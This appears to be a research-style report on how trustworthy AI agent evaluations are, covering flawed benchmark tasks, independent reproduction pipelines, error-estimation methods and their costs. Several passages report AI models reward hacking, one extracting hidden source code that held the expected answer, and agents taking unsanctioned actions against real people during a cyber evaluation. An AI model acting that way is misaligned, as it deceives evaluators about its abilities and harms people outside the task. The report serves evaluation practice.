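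*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used scanners and human review to audit the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench and found faults in 25. Nine had answers that conflicted with the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. The 13 agents in the study passed an average of 20.8% of the tasks on all five attempts. Excluding the faulty tasks raised this average to 40.0%.

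Excluding tasks that agents usually fail raises the average whether or not the tasks are faulty, so the increase is only as trustworthy as the audit. Kirgis and colleagues later discovered that researchers at Amazon had already audited the same tasks. The Amazon team had flagged 24 tasks, including 20 of the 25 that Kirgis and colleagues flagged, so the two human audits disagreed on nine of the 50 tasks. Overlaps like this can help estimate how many errors both audits missed.

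Two models also judged the tasks. Against Kirgis and colleagues' list, GPT-5 had 92% recall and 66% precision, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 96% and 73%. Sonnet's precision may be higher than this, because the Amazon researchers had also flagged four of its nine apparent false alarms. Sonnet found 28 of the 29 tasks that at least one human team considered faulty. Such models are therefore useful for choosing which tasks people should read, but excluding every task Sonnet flagged would probably remove some sound ones.

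Scanners can also miss faults that people notice. After auditing SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set of 731 repair tasks. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes OpenAI's later audit of that set. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks, which AI agents then investigated by running tests and reading the code. After a researcher's final review, 200 tasks were judged broken. Five human engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and this human review identified 249 as broken. The engineers reported tests that accept incomplete repairs as the most common problem in 9.4% of the whole benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the agents.

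OpenAI estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation of the benchmark. The true share could be higher, because the detailed reviews covered only tasks that a filter had flagged, so any faults the filter missed were not counted.

### Successes that broke the rules

OpenAI reports that in METR's evaluation of GPT-5.4, the model's successes at first pointed to a time horizon of roughly 13 hours. People then reviewed the transcripts and found that some successes came from reward hacking, which means getting credit through a shortcut instead of doing the intended task. Counting only legitimate successes lowered the estimate to about 6 hours.

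METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR reviews its runs for cheating. METR runs each task six times, for about 1,000 runs. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, and staff flag some by hand. Several people check the flagged runs and change the scores where necessary. Unflagged runs keep their scores, so the correction depends on how much cheating the automated checks and staff detect.

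A second pipeline with the same tasks and loopholes could easily have produced another estimate of about 13 hours, and that agreement would have made a badly inflated number look more reliable.

Finding the cheating doesn't always settle what the score should be. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

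| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

METR normally counts cheating as failure. This can underestimate ability, since a model that cheats might have solved the task honestly without the shortcut. Discarding the runs avoids assuming that the model would have failed, but it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks it most needed. METR considered none of the three estimates robust. A better estimate would require closing the loopholes and running the tasks again.

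### The errors that each method can see

An audit and a second pipeline are good at finding different errors:

| Error | Audit | Second pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer or impossible task | Can find it, if the reader knows the subject | Inherits it with the items |
| Supplied tests that reject correct work | Can find it by reading failures | Inherits it with the tests |
| An agent exploiting the grader | Can find it by reading successes | Finds it only if the new grader or environment closes the loophole |
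| Code that looks right but isn't | Can easily miss it | Exposes it unless the second team makes the same mistake |
| An assumption that nobody wrote down | Finds it only if the auditor questions it | Exposes it if the second team assumes something else |

The gas-law grader could use the wrong kind of tolerance. The specification accepts answers within 1% of the true pressure, but the code accepts answers that differ from it by less than 0.01 atmospheres. An auditor may well overlook this because 1% is also written as 0.01. If the true pressure is 1.5 atmospheres, the code rejects 1.512, which is only 0.8% too high. If the true pressure is 0.5, it accepts 0.508, which is 1.6% too high.

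Testing the grader's edge cases would reveal this mistake, unless the auditor tried only a true pressure of 1, where both rules give the same result. A second team writing its own grader would probably calculate a percentage. The two graders would then disagree on answers near the limit, which would reveal the mistake without the team having to suspect that line.

For SWE-bench Verified, the audit was more useful than a second pipeline would have been. The tests come with the problems, so a second pipeline would also have rejected the repairs that didn't name a function "get_annotation". A second team could write new tests from the problem descriptions, but that would mean building part of a new evaluation.

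Reading transcripts also does little to catch errors made later, in the analysis. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a setting that limits how extreme a fitted curve can be. The mistake had affected its published measurements, and no one could have found it by reading the agents' transcripts. Auditors can look for such mistakes in the analysis code, and a second team can do so by calculating the result from the item-level scores with its own code.

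Brodeur and colleagues provide the closest thing to a direct comparison of auditing and rewriting. Some of their teams inspected an article's original code and also rewrote its analysis in different statistical software. Of 23 rewrites, 10 gave results with minor differences and 3 gave results with major ones (13%, with a 95% interval of about 3% to 34%). Teams found two of the three major differences when they both used different software and examined the original code. The rewrites were not independent reproductions, because the teams had the original code, and some of the minor differences may have come from the software rather than from mistakes.

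## Estimating how many errors a second pipeline catches and misses

A second pipeline can miss an error in the first one for two reasons. It may repeat the error, or the error may change the results too little for the teams to notice. Let c be the share of errors that the second pipeline repeats, and s the share of the others that are large enough to exceed the tolerance. Of the errors that got past the builders' own tests, comparing the pipelines finds the share

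(1 − c) × s

Suppose a pipeline starts with 10 errors and its builders' tests catch 6 of them. (All numbers here are invented.) The second pipeline repeats 40% of the remaining 4, so c = 0.4, and 70% of the errors it doesn't repeat are large enough to notice, so s = 0.7. Comparing the two pipelines' results then reveals 0.6 × 0.7 = 42% of the 4 errors, or about 1.7. Of the other 2.3, 1.6 are in both pipelines and 0.7 are too small to notice.

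The number found changes with c and s as follows:

| | s = 0.5 | s = 0.7 | s = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| c = 0.2 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 2.9 |
| c = 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| c = 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.4 |

Starting from the middle of the table, lowering c by 0.2 helps slightly more than raising s by 0.2. The formula multiplies 1 − c by s, so a small increase in the smaller of the two helps more. Once both pipelines exist, it is too late to change c, but the teams can still raise s by adding runs, tightening the tolerance or comparing item by item.

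Better tests probably make both factors worse, because the errors they miss are more often small or due to misunderstandings that a second team could share. The formula also doesn't account for errors that cancel out in the total score, or for the time the teams spend investigating the second pipeline's own mistakes.

### Whether an error is noticeable depends on the model

The same fault can ruin one model's score and leave another's almost unchanged. For the cybersecurity audit, Berriche and colleagues published scores for each model under alternative settings, so one can count how many models would have exposed each difference at a tolerance of 3 points:

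| How the two pipelines differ | Benchmark | Models that move by more than 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature and related settings come from the paper or from the code | CyberMetric | 2 of 10 |
| The whole output must match the key, or a pattern search picks out the letter | RedSage-Bench | 5 of 10 |
| The beginning of the output must match the key, or a pattern search picks out the letter | RedSage-Bench | 1 of 10 |
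| The score uses written answers or the probabilities of the options | RedSage-Bench | 4 of 8 |
| Related attackers earn no credit or some credit | CTI-Bench | 10 of 10 |

The scores of GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed by less than 1 point in each of the first three rows. Two pipelines tested only on these models would have agreed closely, and the faults would have stayed in the code until someone tested a model that follows instructions less reliably. Running both pipelines on a second model that often ignores formatting instructions is an easy way to raise s.

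The last row comes from applying both rules to the same outputs. The credit rule made an 8-point difference for Sonnet 4.6, but the task has only 50 items, so chance variation between separate runs could easily hide a difference of that size. The teams would need to exchange outputs to detect it.

### How often two graders share an error

In the software experiments, a second program also failed on about 2% or 15% of the inputs where the first one failed, depending on the study. For AI evaluations, the audit's check on its own grader, GPT-5.4, allows a rough calculation. GPT-5.4 got 7 of the 120 hard cases wrong. These cases were 60 outputs in which it had found no answer and 60 where its verdict differed from a simple text-matching rule's. Sonnet 4.6, which regraded most of the stored outputs, disagreed with GPT-5.4 on 5.4% of the no-answer outputs and 1.9% of those where GPT-5.4 and the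 rule differed.

At those rates, the two graders would disagree on about 4 of the 120 cases. Any mistake by GPT-5.4 that Sonnet didn't repeat would show up as a disagreement. With 7 mistakes and about 4 disagreements, Sonnet probably repeated at least 2 or 3 of the mistakes, which makes c for this pair roughly 0.4 or more. Seven mistakes are too few for a reliable estimate, but the result is a reason for caution about the graders' overall agreement of 99.6%, since most of those verdicts were easy.

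The value of c also depends on which second pipeline the team builds. *Rollout Cards* (2026) compares how three public implementations of GPQA would grade an answer that hedges between options. One would give it zero, another would mark it wrong, and the third, which compares the probabilities of the options, would probably mark it correct. A team comparing the first two would see no disagreement on this item, but would probably see one if it compared either of them with the third.

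### Estimating shared errors from the number of discrepancies

In clinical trials, two programmers often write the same statistical analysis separately and compare the outputs. Zheng's *Probability of Undetectable Error in Independent Dual Programming Validation* (2019) uses the number of discrepancies between them to estimate how many errors neither programmer noticed. The model divides the program into m steps and assumes that:

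- each programmer makes at most one error per step;
- the programmers make errors at random and independently of each other;
- the outputs differ if only one of them makes an error in a step;
- nobody notices if both make an error in the same step.

Suppose the programmers average λ₁ and λ₂ errors per step. For steps of length 1, the expected numbers per step are

discrepancies: (λ₁ + λ₂)e^(−(λ₁ + λ₂))

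unnoticed errors: λ₁λ₂e^(−(λ₁ + λ₂))

The exponential factor comes from the Poisson distribution, a standard model for rare random events, and is close to 1 when errors are rare. The programmers don't know λ₁ or λ₂, but they can count the discrepancies, D. Zheng uses D to estimate the average of the two rates, λ, and then an upper limit on the expected number of unnoticed errors:

λ = (1 − √(1 − 4D/m))/4

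unnoticed errors ≤ mλ²e^(−2λ)

This is an upper limit because, for a given total error rate, the product λ₁λ₂ is largest when the two rates are equal.

With 8 discrepancies in 200 steps, λ is about 0.021, and the programmers should expect at most 0.08 unnoticed errors. With 16 discrepancies, the limit is 0.35. Doubling the discrepancies roughly quadruples the limit, so the teams should worry more about missed errors when a comparison finds many discrepancies.

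The 0.08 figure is so low mainly because the model assumes independence. At these error rates, independence implies that the second programmer repeats only about 2% of the first one's errors. Suppose instead that the second programmer repeats 40% of them, and that 4 of the 8 discrepancies were the first programmer's errors. The first programmer then made 4/0.6 = 6.7 errors, and 2.7 went unnoticed, which is about 30 times Zheng's limit.

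Zheng checked the formulas with a simulation of 6,000 steps, repeated 5,000 times for each pair of error rates. The formulas for discrepancies and unnoticed errors fit well. The upper limit was close when the two rates were equal and almost three times too high when they were 0.01 and 0.09. But the simulated programmers made their errors independently, so the simulation tests the algebra, not whether real programmers' errors are independent. Zheng notes that in practice most unnoticed errors come from algorithms and data-handling conventions based on the trial's planning documents. Both programmers work from those documents, so these are the errors they are least likely to make independently.

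The formula is also hard to apply to an evaluation pipeline because nobody knows how many steps a pipeline has. If the teams divide the same program into 50 steps instead of 200, the limit for 8 discrepancies rises from 0.08 to 0.41.

The formula also treats every discrepancy as a programmer's error. *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026) classifies 420 claims from 20 papers that an AI agent failed to reproduce. The agent's own errors accounted for 48 of them, vague descriptions of the analysis for 47, and suspected errors in extracting or grading the claims for another 20. In *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026), where agents rewrote social-science analyses from the published papers, the largest share of discrepancies came from mismatches between a paper and its original code. The agents' errors came second, though the strongest agents made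 far fewer. Teams should therefore find the cause of each discrepancy before they put a number into Zheng's formula.

Zheng's method for outsourced work may be more useful to evaluators. In it, a company checks a random sample of a supplier's programs and scales up the result. If a second team reproduces 5 of a developer's 50 evaluations and finds 3 errors in the original pipelines, the estimate for all 50 is 30 errors, not counting any that both teams made. This works only if the team chooses the 5 at random.

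### Capture-recapture

Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching, marking and releasing some animals, then counting how many in a second catch are marked. Software engineers have used this method, called capture-recapture, since 1992 to estimate how many errors remain undiscovered, according to the review *capture recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*.

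If two reviewers find n₁ and n₂ errors, and k errors are on both lists, the estimated total is n₁n₂/k. Suppose the first reviewer finds 8 errors and the second finds 6, including 4 of those 8. The second reviewer found half of the errors on the first one's list, so a reasonable guess is that the second reviewer found half of all errors, which would make the total 12. The two lists contain 10 different errors, which leaves about 2 undiscovered.

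El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, tested six such estimators on simulated code reviews and preferred a version by Chapman, (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)/(k + 1) − 1. It gives 11.6 in this example and still gives an estimate when the lists have nothing in common.

Both formulas assume that every error is equally easy to find. In one of El-Emam and Laitenberger's simulations, a program had 10 easy errors and 20 hard ones. Each reviewer had a 72% chance of finding each easy error and an 8% chance of finding each hard one. The two reviewers mostly found the same easy errors, and this large overlap made it look as if few errors were left to find. The typical estimate was 13 errors with the simple formula and 14 with Chapman's, when the true number was 30. When all 30 errors were easy, Chapman's typical estimate was 30.

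In *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam also report that the method underestimates the number of remaining faults because software reviews don't fully meet its assumptions. They improved the estimates with a correction based on past experience, but evaluators don't have a comparable record yet.

Two human audits of τ-bench's airline tasks flagged 25 and 24 tasks, with 20 in common. The estimated total is therefore 25 × 24/20 = 30 faulty tasks. Together the audits flagged 29 different tasks, which suggests that they missed only one. However, Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged five tasks that neither audit had listed. If even two of those are faulty, the estimate is too low. The calculation also assumes that every task the audits flagged is faulty.

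Comparing two pipelines produces only one list of errors, and capture-recapture needs two. An audit of the first pipeline could supply the second list, but audits and comparisons are good at finding different errors. The lists would overlap little even if together they included nearly every error, so the estimated total would be too high. The teams can reduce this problem by counting only errors that both methods could have found. They could also get a second list of the same kind by building a third pipeline and comparing it with the first, but errors that all three pipelines share would appear on neither list.

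Those shared errors can be large. *SciCode-Verified* (2026) audited a scientific programming benchmark and found 263 defects in its 65 test problems. After the auditors corrected what they could and dropped one problem, the scores of twelve leading models on the benchmark's subproblems rose from 45–60% to 84–98%. A capture-recapture estimate comparing pipelines that used the original problems would not have counted these defects.

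### Planting known errors

A more direct way to measure the catch rate is to put known errors into a pipeline and count how many the comparison reveals. If it reveals 21 of 50, the estimated catch rate is 42%, with a 95% interval from about 29% to 56%.

Software researchers have long tested their checking methods by planting faults. Xue (2026), in *Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation*, cites a 2014 study in which success at detecting planted faults was correlated with success at detecting real ones. The result may not carry over to evaluation pipelines, so the planted errors should resemble real ones. *Towards Evaluation Engineering* (2026), a study of problems reported in evaluation software, describes some that could be planted, including broken outside dependencies, mistakes in algorithms and mismatched interfaces between services. Because people report the problems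 they notice, the planted errors should also include silent faults. *Rollout Cards* describes a public library that shortens overlong prompts and records the results as if the model had seen them in full.

The measured catch rate can depend heavily on the mix of errors tested. *scicode-lint* (2026) describes an AI-based checker for scientific code. In 50 short programs containing 148 planted bugs, the checker found 85.1% of the bugs, and 58.0% of its reports were correct. On code that people had labelled, it found every case of one type of data leakage (where information from the test data gets into training) but only 18% of another. An experimenter who planted both types could get an average anywhere between 18% and 100% by changing the proportion of each.

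The experimenter also needs a complete list of the errors in the test programs. The programs for scicode-lint turned out to contain 27 real bugs that nobody had planted. Xue planted faults in records of trading agents' actions and later discovered that one change had broken two rules, although the answer key listed only one violation. AI auditors that reported the second violation had lost marks for a correct finding. *SciCoQA* (2026), which tests whether models can find mismatches between papers and their code, also has an incomplete list, so it reports only the share of known mismatches found and doesn't penalise additional findings.

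Some test cases should contain no planted errors. In Xue's corrected experiment, one auditor, deepseek-v4-pro, was better than the other at naming both faults when there were two, but it also reported faults in 98 of 100 records that had none. Similarly, a pair of pipelines with a very narrow tolerance would catch every planted error but also flag every sound pipeline.

If a planted error affects only scoring, the experimenter should score the same stored outputs with both the faulty and correct versions. Xue compared trading agents in two market simulators and found that separate runs produced the same sequence of decisions in only 19.8% of pairs. Xue isolated the simulator's effect by replaying stored responses in both simulators. To test errors in prompts or generation settings, the experimenter has to generate new outputs, and should repeat the runs because outputs can vary between them.

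Planted errors measure s, the share of errors large enough to notice, but provide almost no information about c, because the second pipeline almost certainly won't contain an error that an experimenter added to the first by hand. To measure c, researchers need errors that builders make themselves.

### Which failure modes a second pipeline would reveal

The 15 failure modes in the cybersecurity audit came from real builders. In the table, this report's author judges whether a second pipeline would reveal each one, based on how the fault works. Berriche and colleagues did not test this. "Likely" means that an ordinary second team would probably do something different and get a different result. "Possible" means that it could easily make the same choice.

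| Failure mode | Benchmarks affected | Second pipeline shares only the items and key | It also shares the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow range of questions | 5 | No | No |
| Wrong answer keys | 7 | No | No |
| Models copy a placeholder from the prompt | 1 | Likely | No |
| Prompt conflicts with the wording of questions | 1 | Possible | Possible |
| Prompt leads a model to answer in the wrong form | 2 | Likely | Possible |
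| Stop rule cuts off the answer | 2 | Likely | Likely |
| Output limit is too low for the host | 1 | Likely | Likely |
| Paper and code give different generation settings | 1 | Likely | Likely |
| Reasonable extraction rules give different answers | 2 | Likely | Likely |
| Total leaves out unreadable answers | 3 | Likely | Likely |
| Similar benchmarks score in opposite directions | 2 | No | No |
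| Score depends on the style of prompting | 1 | Possible | No |
| Written answers and option probabilities give different scores | 2 | Possible | Possible |
| Rules for partial credit differ | 2 | Likely | Likely |
| Scores with different denominators are compared | 2 | Likely | Likely |

If the second pipeline also shares the code, the comparison is only a rerun. It reveals none of these errors, except perhaps the output limit, which a different host might accept.

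When the pipelines share only the items and answer key, a second pipeline cannot catch three of the 15 failure modes, which account for 14 of the audit's 34 findings. Wrong answer keys alone affected seven of the eight benchmarks. If the pipelines also share the prompt, the number of findings that a second pipeline cannot catch rises from 14 to 16.

The builders' own tests would probably have caught 9 of the findings marked "likely": the copied placeholder, the stop rule, the output limit and both denominator problems. Another 7, the narrow question ranges and the opposite scoring directions, aren't really errors within one pipeline. Of the remaining 18, a second pipeline sharing only the items and key would probably reveal 7 and might reveal another 4, or between 39% and 61%. In the simple model, c is therefore between about 0.4 and 0.6. The catch rate is lower than c because some disagreements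 would be too small to notice.

This range is rough. It weights every finding equally, assumes the builders test their pipelines well, and comes from eight benchmarks on one subject. Another reader could reasonably change several verdicts in the table.

### The experiment that would measure the catch rate

No published study appears to have measured how many errors a second pipeline catches in an AI evaluation after the first pipeline's own tests have been run. Researchers compare pipelines, but usually without knowing how many errors there were to find. For example, *dQwen3.5* (2026) checks a rewritten harness against published scores in 18 cases. The median difference was about 2 points, which the paper presents as support for the new harness. Two coding results differed by about 13 points because the original scripts used different generation or processing choices. A comparison can therefore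 reveal choices that were left unspecified, but the two pipelines could still share errors in the other 16 cases, where the differences were smaller.

The closest measurement concerns graders for programming contests. *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026) used coding agents to write new tests for 106 problems from the contest site AtCoder. One agent, Codex, wrote tests that exposed 589 faulty programs the official tests had accepted. On programs that the official tests had rejected, the agents' tests caught almost as many bugs, and the weakest of the five agents fell 1.7 percentage points short. A separately written grader can evidently find many mistakes in an established one. But the study doesn't give a catch rate, because nobody knows how many faulty programs passed both sets of tests.

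An experiment could use six evaluations, including multiple-choice tests, written answers graded by a model, and agent tasks. For each evaluation, six teams would build a pipeline from the same specification without contacting each other. Some teams would consist of people, and others would use coding agents from different developers. Each team would run its usual tests, record the errors it found, and then freeze its pipeline.

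Auditors would then list the errors that remain in each pipeline. They should finish a first list before seeing where the pipelines disagree, because otherwise it would contain too many of the errors that comparisons find easily. Subject experts would also need to answer a sample of the items themselves to look for mistakes that all six teams inherited.

Each of the six pipelines can be the first, with any of the other five as the second, giving 30 pairings per evaluation. For every error left in the first pipeline, the researchers would record whether the second repeats it and, if not, whether the two pipelines' results differ by more than a tolerance fixed in advance. They could calculate c and s directly from these records. If each pipeline had four errors left, the experiment would cover 144 errors. Errors in the same evaluation tend to have related causes, so adding evaluations would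 improve the estimate more than adding teams. The researchers could also plant errors of different sizes in copies of the pipelines to see how s changes with the tolerance, and leave some copies untouched to count false alarms.

Finally, instead of building a second pipeline, some teams should spend the time on more tests or a code audit of the first. Even if comparing the two pipelines found 42% of the remaining errors, an extra week of testing might have found the same ones.

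## Costs and the choice of which evaluations to reproduce

The cost of a second pipeline partly determines whether it is a better use of a week than more testing. The second team has to pay for writing the pipeline, running the model, building any environment, human grading, secure access and investigating disagreements, and the work may delay a model's release. Published figures cover the first three fairly well, but the rest have to be estimated.

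### What each part costs

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) runs many models on many agent benchmarks with shared software. Before it existed, setting up a single benchmark could take a person-week, as Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) report in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*. That is close to the roughly 48 hours per program in Knight and Leveson's experiment. HAL's software cut set-up to hours, but two teams that used it would share its faults. Pipelines also need upkeep. When OpenAI removed one setting from its interface, several of HAL's agents stopped working until the team repaired them, and a second pipeline would double that kind of work.

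Running models for HAL's first 21,730 attempts at tasks cost about $40,000, or an average of $1.84 each, but costs varied widely. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) breaks them down by benchmark. The median run cost $22 on τ-bench's airline tasks, $163 on 50 software repairs from SWE-bench Verified, and $276 on 300 web-browsing tasks. The most expensive run cost $2,829, on GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose assistants. A single software repair cost from $0.08 to $32, depending on the model and the harness.

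The price of a comparison also depends on the tolerance. Under the simple statistical model used earlier for GPQA Diamond, a 50-task benchmark with a pass rate of 50% needs about 44 runs per pipeline for an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference. At $163 a run, that costs about $7,200 per pipeline. Detecting a 10-point difference would take four runs per pipeline, or about $650.

Ndzomga suggests saving money by running only the tasks that 30–70% of earlier agents passed. This removes 44–70% of the tasks and mostly preserves the ranking of agents, although it predicts their actual scores less well. A reproduction can do without that prediction, because the two pipelines' results on the reduced set can be compared directly. But a given model probably passes these mid-difficulty tasks only some of the time, so they give the noisiest comparison. A cheap reproduction would do better with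 tasks that the model nearly always passed or nearly always failed in repeated runs of the first pipeline, where even a few reversals suggest a fault. It should also include a random sample of tasks to estimate the overall gap between the pipelines.

The UK's AI Security Institute has released optstop, a tool that stops running a task once the estimate for that task is precise or stable enough. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science still regards it as an open question whether using cheaper versions of evaluations is good practice.

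Money spent on runs can also be wasted. Kapoor and colleagues paid for a large set of τ-bench runs, then had to throw out those results after an automated review of the logs showed that one harness leaked test data to the agent.

AISI's hardest cyber range, a simulated company network called Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* (2026). The agent starts with no login details and has to take control of the network's research section. AISI published results from the range in December 2026, and Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the median figures for each model that solved it. GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

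AISI had help from a security company, SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. Even so, a misconfigured router let the agent pretend that its connections came from inside the network, so it could reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. AISI also had to turn off one of Windows' security features because it didn't work well on simulated machines.

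The cost of human grading is rarely published, but the amount of work is sometimes known. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems, for a total of at least 828 reviews. If each review took half an hour and an engineer's time cost $100 an hour, the reviews would have cost about $41,000. Most reproductions need far less human grading, since people only have to check a sample of verdicts and the cases where the graders disagree.

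A second team that handles dangerous test items or a model without safeguards needs protected computers, vetted staff and legal agreements. Security tests also need strong barriers between the agent and the internet. During a routine AISI cyber evaluation in 2026, agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI has since changed the security of its testing and says more work remains. Anyone who builds a second cyber range takes on the same risk and has to pay for similar protection.

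Investigating disagreements is the hardest part of a reproduction to predict, because the number of disagreements is unknown until both pipelines have run. The teams that rechecked economics and political science papers for Brodeur and colleagues spent 13 days on average, though that included running the original code. If two pipelines agree on nearly everything, the investigation may take only a day or two.

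Reproducing an evaluation takes time, and outside testers already get little of it before a release. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological capabilities, five business days with its Astra model, but SecureBio got four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Four days is too short to write a pipeline, run it and trace disagreements with the first team's results, so the second team would have to finish its pipeline on an older model beforehand and keep the days of access for the runs.

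### Two budgets

The first budget below is for a multiple-choice test the size of GPQA Diamond, with 198 questions and eight runs. It assumes 10,000 output tokens per answer at $75 per million, the price of Claude Opus 4.1 in September 2025. The second is for a cyber range like Zero Energy, with ten runs at GPT-6 Astra's median cost. Staff time costs $100 an hour in both. The staff hours are assumptions, except those for the environment, which equal five months of one engineer's time. AISI probably used more, but a second team could work from a finished design.

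| Part | Multiple-choice test | Cyber range |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the pipeline | 30 hours, $3,000 | 80 hours, $8,000 |
| Model runs | $1,200 | $4,300 |
| Execution environment | None | 800 hours, $80,000 |
| Human grading | 5 hours, $500 | 40 hours, $4,000 |
| Secure access | None | 80 hours, $8,000 |
| Investigating disagreements | 20 hours, $2,000 | 100 hours, $10,000 |
| Total | $6,700 | $114,300 |

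Writing the pipeline is the largest cost for the multiple-choice test, and staff time as a whole makes up 82% of the total. With a cheap model such as Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was priced at $0.40 per million output tokens, the runs would cost about $6.

The environment takes 70% of the cyber range's budget and the model runs take 4%. The second team could save most of the $80,000 by borrowing AISI's range, but it would then be using the same misconfigured router. Also, with ten runs on each range, only a large difference in success rates would be statistically significant. If the model succeeded in all ten runs on the first range, it would have to fail about half of its runs on the second.

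Model runs can account for most of the cost when an evaluation has many long tasks and a simple environment. For instance, eight runs of ARC Prize's puzzle games would cost more than either entire budget. A second team should therefore estimate the cost of a single run before deciding where to save money.

### What coding agents make cheaper

Coding agents reduce the cost of writing software. If they cut the hours for writing the pipeline by 80%, the multiple-choice budget would fall from $6,700 to $4,300, and almost half of that would go to investigating disagreements.

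For the cyber range, the saving depends on how much of the environment an agent can build. An agent can write configuration files quickly, but someone still has to check that the network behaves as intended and that nothing can escape from it. If agents halved the environment work and cut the pipeline work by 80%, the total would drop to about $68,000, and the environment would still account for well over half of that.

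Agents don't reduce the cost of querying the model under test, and they can't negotiate access to it. They can help trace a disagreement by comparing logs and rerunning samples, but someone has to decide whether the cause is an error or a choice the specification left open. Agents can even add to this work. If an agent makes it easy to build five pipelines instead of one, the team has five sets of discrepancies to investigate, some of which will be the agent's own mistakes.

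To keep the pipelines independent, the teams could spend some of the savings on a second agent from another developer or on paying a person to write the grader by hand.

### Double programming in clinical trials

Drug companies have faced the same choice for decades. A clinical trial produces hundreds of datasets, tables and figures, each from its own program, and a mistake in one of them could affect whether a drug gets approved. The usual check is independent double programming, the practice that Zheng's error model describes. Two programmers get the same data, specifications and statistical analysis plan. One writes the program whose output goes into the trial report, and the other writes a separate program to produce the same output. They then trace every difference to its cause.

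Gupta (2025), a trainer in statistical programming, writes in *Is Double Programming Really Required For Validation?* that thirty years ago double programming was the only practical way to remove the risk of wrong results. When the two programmers' results differ, it is usually because one of them forgot a condition or a detail of the specification.

*Next Generation QC Workflow Optimization*, an industry working group report by Finnemeyer and Phares, gives further reasons why companies preferred double programming. Programmers consider it a better method than code review. Most analysis programs serve only one study and keep changing as its data come in, so it has not seemed worthwhile to validate each one as general-purpose software. Double programming also gives regulators clear evidence that somebody reproduced the result. Evaluation pipelines resemble these analysis programs, since builders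 often write them for one test and change them for each new model.

The same report lists three weaknesses of double programming. It takes two people to produce one output. The second programmer usually checks against the first one's results, and sometimes the code, so the work can turn into reverse-engineering the first programmer's errors. Both programmers also rely on the same specification and can misunderstand it in the same way.

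Randall and Coar (2020) explain in *Assessing Performance of Risk-based Testing* that an overly detailed specification makes this worse, because the two programs can end up so similar that neither person asks whether the specification makes sense.

The main complaint about double programming is that it wastes effort. Gupta estimates that up to 80% of the standard datasets in a clinical trial follow set patterns and could be produced automatically with minimal checking, leaving only 20% that still need double programming. US regulators require companies to submit the data but don't prescribe how to validate them. Gupta advises a company that sells an AI-based alternative, so this estimate deserves some caution. But Randall and Coar, who work on trials and call full independent reproduction the gold standard, also think it is poor value for outputs with little influence on decisions. In their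 experience, early effort improves quality a lot, but the gains then shrink.

Companies have been slow to act on this advice. In the working group's internal survey, programmers reported that they used the most thorough method for all the standardised datasets. Finnemeyer and Phares attribute such habits to risk aversion, since nobody wants to be responsible for choosing a lighter check when a programming error could be disastrous.

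### Matching the check to the risk

Gamble, Lewis and colleagues (2024) developed a scheme for deciding which programs to check by independent programming, and described it in *Determining a risk-proportionate approach to the validation of statistical programming for clinical trials*. They first surveyed Britain's registered academic trials units. Of the 31 that replied, 24 used independent programming, mostly for a trial's main outcome, but only three of the 24 had made that choice as part of a formal risk assessment.

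The team then drafted a scheme and revised it at two workshops, the second with an inspector from the UK medicines regulator. The scheme groups programs by purpose and rates the impact and likelihood of an error in each group. Other factors are how complex the program is, how often people will use it, whether its content is fixed in advance, and whether anyone may need to reproduce its output.

| Purpose of the program | Impact of an error | Likelihood | Check |
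|---|---|---|---|
| Assigning patients to treatments at random | Catastrophic | Unlikely | Depends on complexity; testing the output may be enough for standard commands |
| Exploring the data | Minor | Unlikely | None |
| Finding mistakes in the data | Moderate | Possible | Tests on altered data; no independent programming |
| Calculating new variables | Major | Possible | Independent programming if complex; otherwise code review and output checks |
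| Monitoring the trial | Major | Possible | Independent programming for safety and key decisions; lighter checks or none elsewhere |
| Interim and final analysis | Major or catastrophic | Possible | Independent programming for the main outcome, safety and complex secondary outcomes |

The first row shows why impact alone is a poor guide. An error in assigning patients could ruin a trial, but such an error is unlikely if the program uses a well-tested standard command, so testing the program's output may be enough.

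The scheme depends on professional judgement, and Gamble and colleagues did not measure how many errors it catches or misses. They also concede that the risk assessment takes experienced statisticians' time. A simpler rule would be to double program the main outcome in every trial, as many units already do. But a complicated calculation behind a less prominent result could carry a larger risk and go unchecked.

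### A version for AI evaluations

The same approach can work for evaluations. Suppose an error that survives the builders' own tests has a chance q of leading to the wrong decision, a second pipeline would catch a share r of such errors, and the wrong decision would cost L. A reproduction that costs C is worth its price if

q × r × L > C

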